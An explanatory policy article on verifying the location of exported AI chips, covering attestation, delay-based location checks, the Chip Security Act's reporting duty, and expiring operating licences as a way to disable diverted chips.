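# Acting on missing, failed or anomalous AI chip attestations

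## What an AI chip attestation is and how it can go missing, fail or look wrong

An AI chip attestation is a cryptographically signed report that proves a chip's identity and states its configuration. The chips are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. Today the verifier, which checks the report, is usually the company that designed the chip. Attestation began as a security feature for customers who rent machines in someone else's building and want proof that the machines are genuine and running the right software. Governments have become interested in it because of export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but US officials have few means of finding out where a chip is once it has left the exporter's hands.

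*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Washington research centre CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling is a form of diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export licence, or a treaty, does not allow. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it, and it could be diverted at each sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require a way of verifying the location of exported AI chips. An international agreement on AI would also need a way to verify chip locations, but a treaty body (an international organisation that checks compliance) would take the place of the Bureau of Industry and Security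 (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls.

These plans work best when reports arrive and are in order, and it is harder to decide what to do when they aren't. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 1,000 chips under a US export licence. Until Monday night, every chip returns a valid report whenever the verifier asks for one. On Tuesday, none does. A digger may have cut the cable to the building, or the operator may have sold the chips, which are now on their way to China. In either case, the verifier would have the same record, with a last good report on Monday and nothing after it.

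Malaysia is a realistic setting for this. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a November 2026 BIS rule that introduced licence requirements for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A month earlier, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth over $300 million to China on paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

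### How a chip produces a report

In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key, which is not supposed to leave the hardware, and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to a particular genuine chip. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the secret key but cannot make them.

Later, when the chip is installed and running, the verifier sends it a challenge, a long random number never used before. A small protected processor on the chip then takes measurements. Each measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Changing a single character of the firmware produces a completely different hash. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into one message and signs it with its secret key.

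The verifier follows the certificate back to the manufacturer and makes sure that nobody has revoked it. It checks the signature, which shows that the message came from the holder of that key and that nobody altered it on the way. It also does a freshness check by looking for its own random number in the message, since an old report would carry a different number. After these checks, it compares the measurements in the message with the expected values supplied by the firmware's publisher.

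Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service follows this pattern. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told cloud companies outside the United States that they must use the software to prove where their GPUs are. According to *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (CafeF, 2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, each data-centre GPU gets its certificate during manufacture, and the software later gathers readings such as power draw, temperature, configuration and network delay and sends them, signed by the chip, to Nvidia's own server for checking.

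Writers on export controls use "attestation" in different senses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses it to mean only proof of identity. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses it more broadly to mean a device's proof that it is in a certain state and runs particular software. The broader sense matters here because a chip can prove its identity and still report unrecognised firmware.

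IAPS compares attestation to the way a mobile network checks a phone's unique number against a list of stolen handsets before letting it connect. The comparison is loose, because a phone only reports its number, which a thief with the right tools can change, while a GPU has to sign a fresh challenge with a key that the thief should not be able to copy. The serial-number sticker on the outside of a server has a similar weakness to the phone's number. Avellar and Grunewald allow that smugglers may be able to forge serial numbers, and they suggest that inspectors use stickers for a first screening and the attestation of a powered-on chip for confirmation.

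### Bounding distance with a timed reply

None of these steps shows where the chip is. A chip could in principle report its own position using GPS, which is precise to between 3 and 100 metres. But GPS works badly inside data centres, and IAPS estimates that the equipment to fake it costs around $200. Most proposals for locating AI chips therefore use delay-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a known server, called a landmark, to work out the maximum distance between them.

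The arithmetic is short. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, one way. A challenge has to travel to the chip and the reply has to travel back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres, then

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a challenge to one of the 1,000 chips and gets a valid signed reply 6 milliseconds later. The chip is then no more than 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, where Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes market vendors openly selling controlled Nvidia chips. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 6-millisecond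 reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 600-kilometre circle also includes a good part of Sumatra. To narrow down the location, a verifier needs a second and a third landmark whose circles overlap with the first. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than light travels in ordinary glass. This increases the circle's radius to 900 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen.

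The reply time sets only a maximum distance to the chip. Congestion, a roundabout route and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all delay the reply, and nothing can make it arrive sooner than physics permits. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near, but a slow one is very weak evidence that it is far. If the chip in Malaysia takes 40 milliseconds to reply because its traffic goes through an exchange on another continent, the circle has a radius of 4,000 kilometres and includes both Malaysia and southern China. Avellar and Grunewald note that a malicious holder could deliberately route traffic along a circuitous path to hide a chip's location.

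They also mention the opposite trick, making replies faster with private high-speed lines. No line beats the speed of light, so this works only against a verifier who assumes that signals travel slower than the physical limit. Verifiers can get tighter estimates by assuming the speeds of ordinary internet traffic, which takes indirect routes. A holder who leases dark fibre (spare cable with no other traffic on it) then beats the assumed speed and looks closer than he is. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at anywhere from 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the algorithm, and the sharper figures seem likely to depend more on assumptions of this sort.

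A coarse location estimate is often enough for export control. IAPS thinks that finding a chip anywhere in the world still involves several unresolved difficulties, but that chip designers could soon use software to tackle the narrower problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing the method for its Blackwell generation. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

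This assumes that the signing key is inside the chip. If the chip is in Shenzhen and a relay in Malaysia passes the challenge along, the detour adds 26 milliseconds and the trick fails. If someone has extracted the key and put it on a server in Malaysia, the reply comes back in 6 milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel treat extraction by people with physical access as a real possibility and propose recognising a GPU by the quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

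### Two policies

In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334, a general architecture for remote attestation. Its division of roles fits export controls well, though it was not written for them, and its names for those roles are useful.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role involves | Who would fill it at the Malaysian site |
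|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | Each of the 1,000 chips |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The maker, or whoever else publishes the firmware |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | Today, usually the maker |
| Relying party | Receives the result and acts on it | The exporter, BIS or a treaty body |

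Two further roles belong to the people who set the appraisal policies, one for the verifier and one for the relying party. An appraisal policy is the written set of rules that turns a report, or its absence, into a result and a response. RFC 9334 divides it into two policies. The verifier uses an appraisal policy for evidence to decide whether a report is good. That policy covers which certificates to accept, which firmware versions count as current, and how old a reply may be. The relying party uses an appraisal policy for attestation results to decide how to respond to the verifier's answer.

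Engineers have put a great deal of work into the first kind of policy. The second has had far less attention, although it is the one in dispute for exported chips. The cryptography does not determine how BIS should respond when the verifier reports that 1,000 chips in Malaysia returned nothing on Tuesday. BIS could write to the operator, send an inspector, hold up the next shipment, start proceedings, wait a few days or, if the chips had the necessary features, have them disabled.

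The second policy, which treats silence as failure, is easy to apply in ordinary uses of attestation. If a company's server asks a laptop for evidence and the laptop sends nothing, the server refuses to let it onto the network. Refusal does little harm, and the person with the laptop has every reason to fix the fault. An export agency is dealing with chips that are already installed and keep computing whether or not they report, so it has nothing to refuse on the spot. If it treated silence as failure, it could end up accusing a company of smuggling because of a broken router.

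The table also shows that one company can now fill four of the five roles. Nvidia makes the chips, vouches for their keys, publishes expected values for its own firmware and runs the service that checks the reports. When it sells directly to a foreign customer, it is also the exporter who receives the result. This may be tolerable for US export control, where BIS can compel the company to keep records. A treaty body would probably find it harder to accept, because some member states would not want a US firm deciding whose chips pass.

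### Missing, failed and anomalous reports

What reaches the relying party, when it isn't a clean result, falls into three classes.

A missing report is one that does not arrive when it is due. The chips at the Malaysian site, for example, reported for months and then stopped. The other common case is a chip that has never reported at all, such as one that left a distributor in Singapore in March and has not responded to any challenge by September. IAPS lists both among the kinds of behaviour that should draw a regulator's attention. A report can only be missing if there is a schedule, so a policy has to fix how often chips must report. It will normally also set a grace period, which is the time a chip may go without a valid report before there are consequences.

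A failed report arrives but does not pass its signature, certificate or freshness check. For example, the maker may have withdrawn the reply's certificate, perhaps because the key had leaked. Or a reply dated Tuesday may contain the random number from the previous Friday's challenge. Somebody could be replaying a recording to hide that a chip is gone, or software could equally have stored an old message and sent it twice.

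An anomalous report passes every cryptographic check but shows something unexpected about the chip's location, firmware, settings or connections to other chips. Suppose that one of the 1,000 chips answers a landmark in Hong Kong in 5 milliseconds. The chip, or at least its key, must then be within 500 kilometres of Hong Kong, and no part of Malaysia is that close. This is about the most damaging thing a report can show. A much milder anomaly is a firmware measurement that is not on any list of expected values. The operator may have loaded modified firmware to evade a control, or may have installed an official update before the verifier's list included it.

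A verifier can easily label both failed and anomalous reports "fail", but the difference matters to whoever has to act on them. When a report fails, it is uncertain which chip, if any, sent the message. An anomalous report identifies the chip, unless the key has been stolen, and gives a definite fact to raise with the holder.

The class also depends on records outside the chip. A verifier can call a location unexpected only if someone recorded the expected one, which is why IAPS and others want a central registry that lists each chip's identifier, buyer and declared place of use. BIS has no such registry. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building today. For many chips already abroad, a verifier could therefore establish that a reply came from near Singapore but have no declared location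 to compare it with.

A valid report with a slow round trip, such as 40 milliseconds, is hard to classify because it leaves the chip's location open. It is probably best to treat it as a good report on identity and a missing one on location. If a chip has answered in 6 milliseconds for a year and now takes 30, IAPS thinks somebody may have moved it. IAPS adds that a change in the data centre's connections or in the wider internet could cause the same jump, so it treats the jump as a sign that regulators should look further.

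### What silence leaves open

A valid report can arrive only if the chip has power, the reporting software is running, a network path to the verifier is open, the verifier's servers are working, and the chip's holder allows the traffic. When no report arrives, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the verifier can't tell which from the missing report alone. Most of the possible causes are faults that any large data centre has to deal with.

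A missing attestation is normal for some chips, because a chip in a warehouse, a shipping container or a switched-off server cannot answer a challenge, however honest its owner. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method works only once a chip is installed and networked, and that it would not detect diversion in transit. That is a considerable gap, because a chip can pass through many hands between the factory and its final rack.

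The gap also makes it hard to write a rule for chips that have never reported. If the deadline is counted from the day of export, chips still being shipped soon become overdue and fill the verifier's list of missing reports. If it is counted from a chip's first report, a smuggler can keep the chip from ever becoming overdue by making sure it never sends one. The solution is to count from the date on which the buyer declares the chips installed, but this brings back the dependence on paperwork that attestation was meant to reduce.

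An operator can also easily withhold a response. IAPS presents location verification as a way for owners to make checkable claims about their chips, and stresses that it does not let outsiders monitor chips unilaterally. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald sketch, BIS asks exporters or end users to start the exchange with the nearest landmark. An operator who does not want to be located can block the traffic at his own firewall without breaking any cryptography, and the verifier cannot distinguish this from a cut cable.

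If the 1,000 chips in Malaysia come back on Thursday, sign fresh challenges and answer Singapore in 6 milliseconds as before, most of the worry goes away, because chips sold into China do not usually return. Their reports still don't show where they were on Wednesday. If 940 come back and 60 do not, the cable no longer explains why the 60 are missing, and the agency still has to find out what happened to each of them.

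## The case for treating a missing report as a reason to inquire

One view is that the 60 missing chips justify only an inquiry. On this view, an agency with few inspectors can use a missing, failed or anomalous report to decide where to look, but the report proves nothing by itself, and nobody should lose a licence or pay a fine because of it alone.

In their 2024 IAPS paper on location verification, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne list patterns that should draw a regulator's attention, including chips that never report, chips that stop reporting and chips that give impossible locations. An impossible location usually means that something is wrong with the key. Suppose that landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt, a minute apart, each get a reply signed with the same chip's key within 2 milliseconds. A reply that fast means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the landmark, and no chip can travel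 between the two cities in a minute, so somebody has probably copied the key. It is also possible that an engineer entered the wrong address for one of the landmarks.

The value of a lead depends on how the agency would otherwise choose where to look. Suppose, for illustration, that exported chips sit in 1,000 buildings, smugglers have emptied 10 of them, and the agency can make 50 visits a year. If it picks buildings at random, it can expect to find one emptied building every two years. Now suppose that 100 buildings have missing reports, and that 8 of the 10 emptied ones are among them. By visiting 50 of those 100, the agency can expect to find four emptied buildings in a year, eight times as many. The list is therefore very useful for planning visits, but it isn't grounds for a penalty, because fining every operator on it would be wrong in 92 of the 100 cases.

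Writing to operators before visiting them makes each visit more likely to find missing chips. An honest operator whose cable has broken can send the network provider's outage notice, reconnect his chips and let them answer a fresh challenge. If 80 of the 92 innocent operators do this, the list shrinks to 20 buildings, 8 of them emptied, and the agency can visit them all. An operator who has sold his chips can't get a fresh signature from near Singapore unless he kept the keys. Otherwise he has to send a written excuse, which investigators can check and use against him later.

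An inquiry can start on evidence as thin as a missing report because a mistaken inquiry does little harm. Answering a mistaken letter takes an honest operator an hour or two, whereas a mistaken fine or shutdown could drive away the operator's customers. A treaty body has even more reason for caution, because a member state would take an accusation as a diplomatic insult if the report was missing only because of a cut cable.

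Avellar and Grunewald's plan has the same structure. Remote checks come first, and people visit sites only to settle what those checks leave open. Nvidia's new programme looks similar. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, will be able to use Fleet Intelligence to audit some overseas cloud providers, and Nvidia will check customer sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is small next to the estimated 450,000 that smugglers moved into China in two years, and the operators who enrolled before Nvidia made it compulsory presumably had nothing to hide.

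The weakness of this view is that inquiries are slow. A crate of servers can fly from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen in an afternoon, too quickly for an exchange of letters to stop it. An inquiry can still identify the company that let the chips go and stop it from getting more. It therefore makes sense to apply pressure at the next shipment, as existing US export rules already do.

### What exporters must already do when something looks wrong

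An exporter who lawfully ships chips to Malaysia is not normally responsible if a customer later sells them to China, but may be if the exporter knew the customer would do so. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts.

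BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which forms part of the regulations, explains how suspicion can become knowledge. When nothing looks wrong, an exporter can generally take the customer's word and has no duty to check it. The guidance lists red flags, such as a customer offering cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, turning down routine installation and maintenance, or giving a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. An exporter who sees a red flag must inquire, and can go ahead if the answer explains it. Otherwise, he should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS. If he ships anyway, he risks a finding that he had knowledge.

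This is close to the procedure Brass and Aarne want for chips. Suppose the Malaysian operator, whose 1,000 chips have sent nothing for a week, orders 500 more from Nvidia. The list of red flags is not exhaustive, and an unexplained week without reports from all of a customer's chips looks at least as odd as an offer to pay cash, so Nvidia would have to ask the operator for an explanation. If the operator produced an outage notice and all 1,000 chips resumed reporting, Nvidia could ship. If 60 stayed missing and the operator could not account for them, Nvidia would be shipping at its own risk.

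The guidance also bars self-blinding. An exporter must not cut off information that reaches him in the normal course of business, and a policy of avoiding bad news counts against him. Nvidia therefore could not safely mute the alerts in Fleet Intelligence or keep them from its sales staff. The rule has less force for a company that never receives reports. A distributor in Singapore who sells servers but has no access to the maker's verification service has no information to cut off, and can truthfully say he heard nothing about the 1,000 chips with missing reports.

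The red-flag procedure also applies mainly to sales that have yet to happen. Once an exporter knows of a violation involving goods already delivered, the regulations forbid it from servicing, financing or otherwise dealing in them, but they impose no general duty to monitor delivered goods. If the Malaysian operator orders nothing more and asks for no repairs, the exporter has little legal reason to ask about the missing report.

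### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, would create a duty that continues after delivery. The text in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and bills, has two main requirements, both due within 180 days of enactment. Every covered chip would need location verification before export. Anyone with an export licence for such chips would also have to "promptly report" to BIS on obtaining "credible information" that a chip is not at the location on the licence application, that someone has diverted it to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes efforts to "disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the location verification mechanism.

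A draft published by the House Rules Committee in July 2025 and an amendment of 29 August (House Rules Committee, 2025) both moved the reporting deadline from 180 days to one year but kept the words "credible information".

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). This version made an important change to the reporting duty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal background, quotes the committee's wording. Commerce would have to issue a final rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm" that nobody has illegally diverted a covered chip to a destination of concern. The rule would allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism.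 Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce names.

Three months later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a version for the House's 2027 defence bill. It keeps "fail to confirm" and "reasonable time", but the final rule now "may include" the reporting duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

Since then the bill has moved through Congress with the annual defence legislation. Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but does not mention the chip provisions. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott,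 who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the bills had changed very little and that the leaders expected to release the full package within days. The final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment looked likely. It was still undecided whether the reporting duty would be compulsory, as in March, or optional, as in June.

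If the June deadlines are kept and the president signs in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue its final rule. Until then, the rules on knowledge and red flags govern an exporter whose customer's chips have stopped reporting.

### Which mechanisms count, and the clause on kill switches

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim as tagging every chip that leaves the United States, in Eastland's account of a December hearing. The May 2025 text came near to that. The June 2026 text gives Commerce a menu instead:

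- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce judges reliable
- delay-based location verification through a trusted landmark
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill calls the company declarations "attestations", which is confusing because no chip signs them. Each one is a company's statement that it still controls its chips, from operation through repair to disposal. If Commerce accepted declarations from an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, the company's chips would not have to send reports, so only a declaration or an audit could be missing.

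This weakens the bill as a source of leads. If a chip reports every day, an inquiry can begin the day after it leaves. With a yearly inventory, the inquiry may not begin until eleven months later. Rehman also points out that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits.

The clause on kill switches fits the inquiry view better. Under the June text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofenced chip would stop working outside a permitted area. The clause is a rule of construction, which limits how officials and courts may read the Act but does not ban these mechanisms. Another item in the same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, so any power it has elsewhere to demand kill switches would survive. In practice, chips keep running while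 officials inquire, unless Commerce acts under another authority.

The bill's sponsors were at first more open to disabling chips. The May 2025 version would have required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 list of methods to study no longer includes such modification.

### Whether a week of silence is "credible information"

On the wording of May 2025, lawyers could argue either way about the 1,000 silent chips.

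An exporter who preferred not to report would argue that the duty arises when he obtains information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering. A missing report, he would say, is not information about any of these, because a broken router could equally explain it. The tampering clause covers "efforts to disable" the mechanism, which requires someone to be trying to disable it. He would add that if every gap counted, exporters would send BIS so many notices about network faults that asking for credible information would lose its purpose.

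An official who wanted the report would look at the circumstances. Suppose a thousand chips that had reported for months stopped on the same night, and the operator has not explained it and perhaps has not replied. Information can be credible without being proof. An operator who blocks the traffic at his firewall disables location verification just as he would by rewriting the firmware. The official could also borrow from the knowledge standard, under which an exporter can't protect himself by declining to look. If the exporter saw the gap and asked nothing, that suggests he feared the answer.

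The exporter's reading seems better when silence is the only evidence. The analogy to the knowledge standard doesn't quite work, because awareness of a high probability requires much more than a gap in the record, and an inference from wilful avoidance requires evidence of avoidance. But the official is probably right that the silence is reportable once the exporter has asked about it and received no answer, or an answer that doesn't hold up. For example, if an outage notice blames a cut cable and the network provider says the cable was never cut, that is credible information of tampering by most standards.

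However, the May 2025 text did not require anyone to make that inquiry. Exporters had to report what they obtained, so an exporter who asked fewer questions would have less to report. The rule against self-blinding would cover someone who shut off incoming reports, but it is unclear whether it would cover someone who received them and sent no letter. Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, criticises the bill for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms, and the first criticism applies to this clause.

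The 2026 wording removes much of the ambiguity by reversing the burden. Exporters previously had to report when they had evidence that a chip had been diverted, but they must now report when the mechanism has not confirmed that the chip hasn't gone to China or another destination of concern. A location check that gets no reply plainly meets that test, so the exporter must report it once the time for repair has run out, whether or not anyone suspects the operator.

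The two wordings also lead to different results in other cases. In the table, the June 2026 column assumes that Commerce uses location verification and adopts the optional reporting duty.

| What the exporter learns about chips at the Malaysian site | May 2025 wording | June 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 send nothing for a week, with no explanation | Arguable | Notice due when repair time ends |
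| One gives a valid reply from within 500 km of Hong Kong | Report | Notice due |
| One gives a valid reply after 40 milliseconds, which leaves southern China possible | Probably no report | Notice due, read literally |
| All answer Singapore in 6 milliseconds, but the operator has sold them to another Malaysian company | Report | No notice |
| Someone has tampered with the reporting software on one chip | Report | Notice due |

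The fourth row shows a gap in the 2026 text. A sale to an unapproved company inside Malaysia may be the first step in a longer diversion, and the 2025 text would have required the exporter to report it. The 2026 text requires reports only of diversion to destinations of concern, so a prompt reply from near Singapore satisfies it, though other export rules may still forbid the sale. The third row has the opposite problem, because a roundabout internet route would be enough to trigger a notice about a chip that had proved its identity and never moved.

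Even at its strictest, the 2026 wording requires only a notice. The June text treats any breach of the section as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute, so an exporter who fails to send a required notice could face penalties. But the reporting clause does not make a chip's failure to report an offence by the operator. The wording therefore treats a missing report as a reason to inquire, and adds a duty for the exporter to tell BIS about it.

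### What a regulation would have to specify

Commerce would have to make most of the hard decisions when it writes the rule, most obviously how long a "reasonable time" is, since the text gives no number. For a chip that has reported before, the natural date to start counting from is the day its next report was due. One workable arrangement would require the exporter to contact the operator within, say, three days of a missed report, and to notify BIS if the chip has not resumed reporting by day ten. Only the need to repair something justifies the delay, so the exporter should send BIS a valid reply from near Hong Kong the same day.

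The bill's phrase "any covered integrated circuit product" on its face requires a notice for one dead GPU in a building of 1,000. Commerce could let exporters report single failures in a monthly list and require a prompt notice only when a site loses a large share of its chips at once. The list would have to carry over from month to month, or an operator could sell 20 chips at a time and appear only on routine lists. Commerce would also need a way to close the file on a burnt-out chip, because it will never confirm its location again.

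The rule must also settle who contacts the operator first. The verifier sees the gap first, the exporter has the operator's contact details, and BIS has the legal power to demand an answer. If BIS writes first, every operator with a network fault gets a letter from a US enforcement agency. If the exporter writes first, the tone is friendlier, but the exporter has a commercial interest in a good answer, and a guilty operator gets some warning. The June text leaves this open and directs Commerce to seek public comment on which kinds of companies the duty covers, how they should share information and how they should submit notices. The question matters most where the exporter and the verifier are different companies, as with the Singapore distributor. Unless the verifier has to tell the exporter about the gap, the exporter may not know that it owes a notice.

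Commerce would also have to decide what closes an inquiry. A fresh signed reply from the chip would be enough. When a chip cannot reply, officials would need something else, such as a repair invoice, an inspection or a demand to send the chip back. The June text also directs Commerce to clarify how the rule applies in countries with data-localisation laws, which require certain data to stay inside the country. If an operator's own government forbids sending the reports, BIS will go without them indefinitely. The operator could truthfully explain why, but BIS still wouldn't know where the chips are.

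## The case for chips that stop working unless they keep reporting

An inquiry into the 60 missing chips could take weeks, and by then they might be running in Shenzhen. Some researchers would therefore build the response into the chip. In their designs, an AI chip works only while it holds an operating licence, a small signed file that is separate from the export licence BIS grants for the sale. The operating licence expires, and the issuer would renew it only after a valid report from the chip. If the 60 chips had gone to Shenzhen, they would stop working when their operating licences expired, even if nobody at BIS had noticed they were missing.

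Chips could be made to run only with a licence that expires unless they keep reporting. An operator who blocked the reports would then lose the use of the chips within weeks, even if no inspector found them. Today, that operator receives a letter but keeps the chips. Expiring licences would also make smuggling less attractive. If licences last 30 days and a chip has a working life of five years, a smuggler who moves the chip the day after a renewal gets 29 days of use out of it, under 2% of its working life. A buyer who knows this will not pay much, so there is less reason to smuggle the chip.

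Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make such chips part of a larger plan to keep AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments guard enriched uranium. The chips would regularly need a fresh cryptographic signature to keep working, and would disable themselves if they were moved without authorisation or tampered with, or if their licence expired. They compare this to deactivating a stolen iPhone.

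These designs use licences that expire, rather than a lock order like the one sent to a stolen phone, because a smuggler can block an order by unplugging the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a licence that lapses is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. Unplugging a licensed chip only blocks the next licence, so the chip stops working when its current one expires.

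Honest buyers may also benefit. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that such chips would let the United States aim its export controls at particular users instead of whole countries. A Malaysian company that now has to wait for an export licence might then get its chips sooner.

### How an expiring licence works

CNAS calls the file an operating licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described much the same idea in 2024 and call it offline licensing, because the chip can use it without an internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, drew on both reports to work out the simplest version that could run on existing chips.

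In that version, the licence names one chip, carries its own number and grants an amount of computing, which Petrie measures in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a counter that falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting one and does no more work.

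Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip. A 30-day licence would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The counter runs only while the chip is switched on. RAND's researchers had pointed out that a chip loses the rest of its licence when the power goes off, and Petrie's design shares this drawback. He suggests storing several licences on each chip so that a restart does not interrupt work. An operator could also hoard them, so regulators might ask for a signed report showing that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

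A licence of this kind does not show where the chip is. Because the licence is a file, an operator who has sold his chips to a buyer in Shenzhen could keep applying for their licences and email the files to China. Petrie expects false applications and relies on random inspections to expose them. Making renewal depend on delay-based location verification is a stronger arrangement. The issuer would then sign a new licence only after the landmark in Singapore received a quick enough reply, and a chip in Shenzhen would get no licence unless somebody had extracted its key and left it in Malaysia.

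Region locking, or geofencing, puts the same test inside the chip. The chip contacts trusted landmarks and goes into a restricted mode if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted area. No issuer is involved, so nobody can review unusual cases. If replies from a chip in a permitted area slow down, an issuer could investigate and renew the licence anyway, whereas a region lock would restrict the chip. Licences therefore seem the better choice for export control, where most slow replies will probably have harmless causes.

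### What today's chips have and what they lack

Current chips already have some of the features this would need, including the identity keys that attestation relies on. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which Petrie cites in his 2024 paper, also describes a start-up check that the firmware is genuine and a block on returning to older versions. Without that block, an operator could reinstall firmware from before the licence rule. Petrie infers that the H100 has every feature his design strictly needs, but he could not establish how much protected memory is left for recording used licences. It may be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses one bit, 60 bits would last five years with monthly licences or two months with daily ones, and less if the chip restarts often.

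The licence check, the counter and the halt would need new firmware. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought this would be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. He made these rough estimates without the unpublished details of the chips.

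If the mechanism relies on firmware alone, someone with physical access to a chip might tamper with the wires that feed the counter or disable the halt. Petrie thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design, with up to 10,000 small security circuits scattered across a new chip. Each circuit would check for its own licence and also do a necessary job, such as routing data, which it would stop doing when the licence lapsed. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Together, the circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

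Petrie and colleagues propose flexible guarantees, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and applies an updatable set of rules. The second processor could, say, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Designs like these need new hardware. CNAS estimated that developing adequate physical security would take 18 months to four years, after which the new chips would still have to replace the old ones.

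Proponents still expect to need inspectors. Petrie's 2024 plan includes unannounced visits to look for tampering, and CNAS wants inspections and a record of who owns each chip. Hendrycks and colleagues call for more enforcement officers and present the firmware features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as a replacement for export controls.

### Halting, slowing or disconnecting a chip

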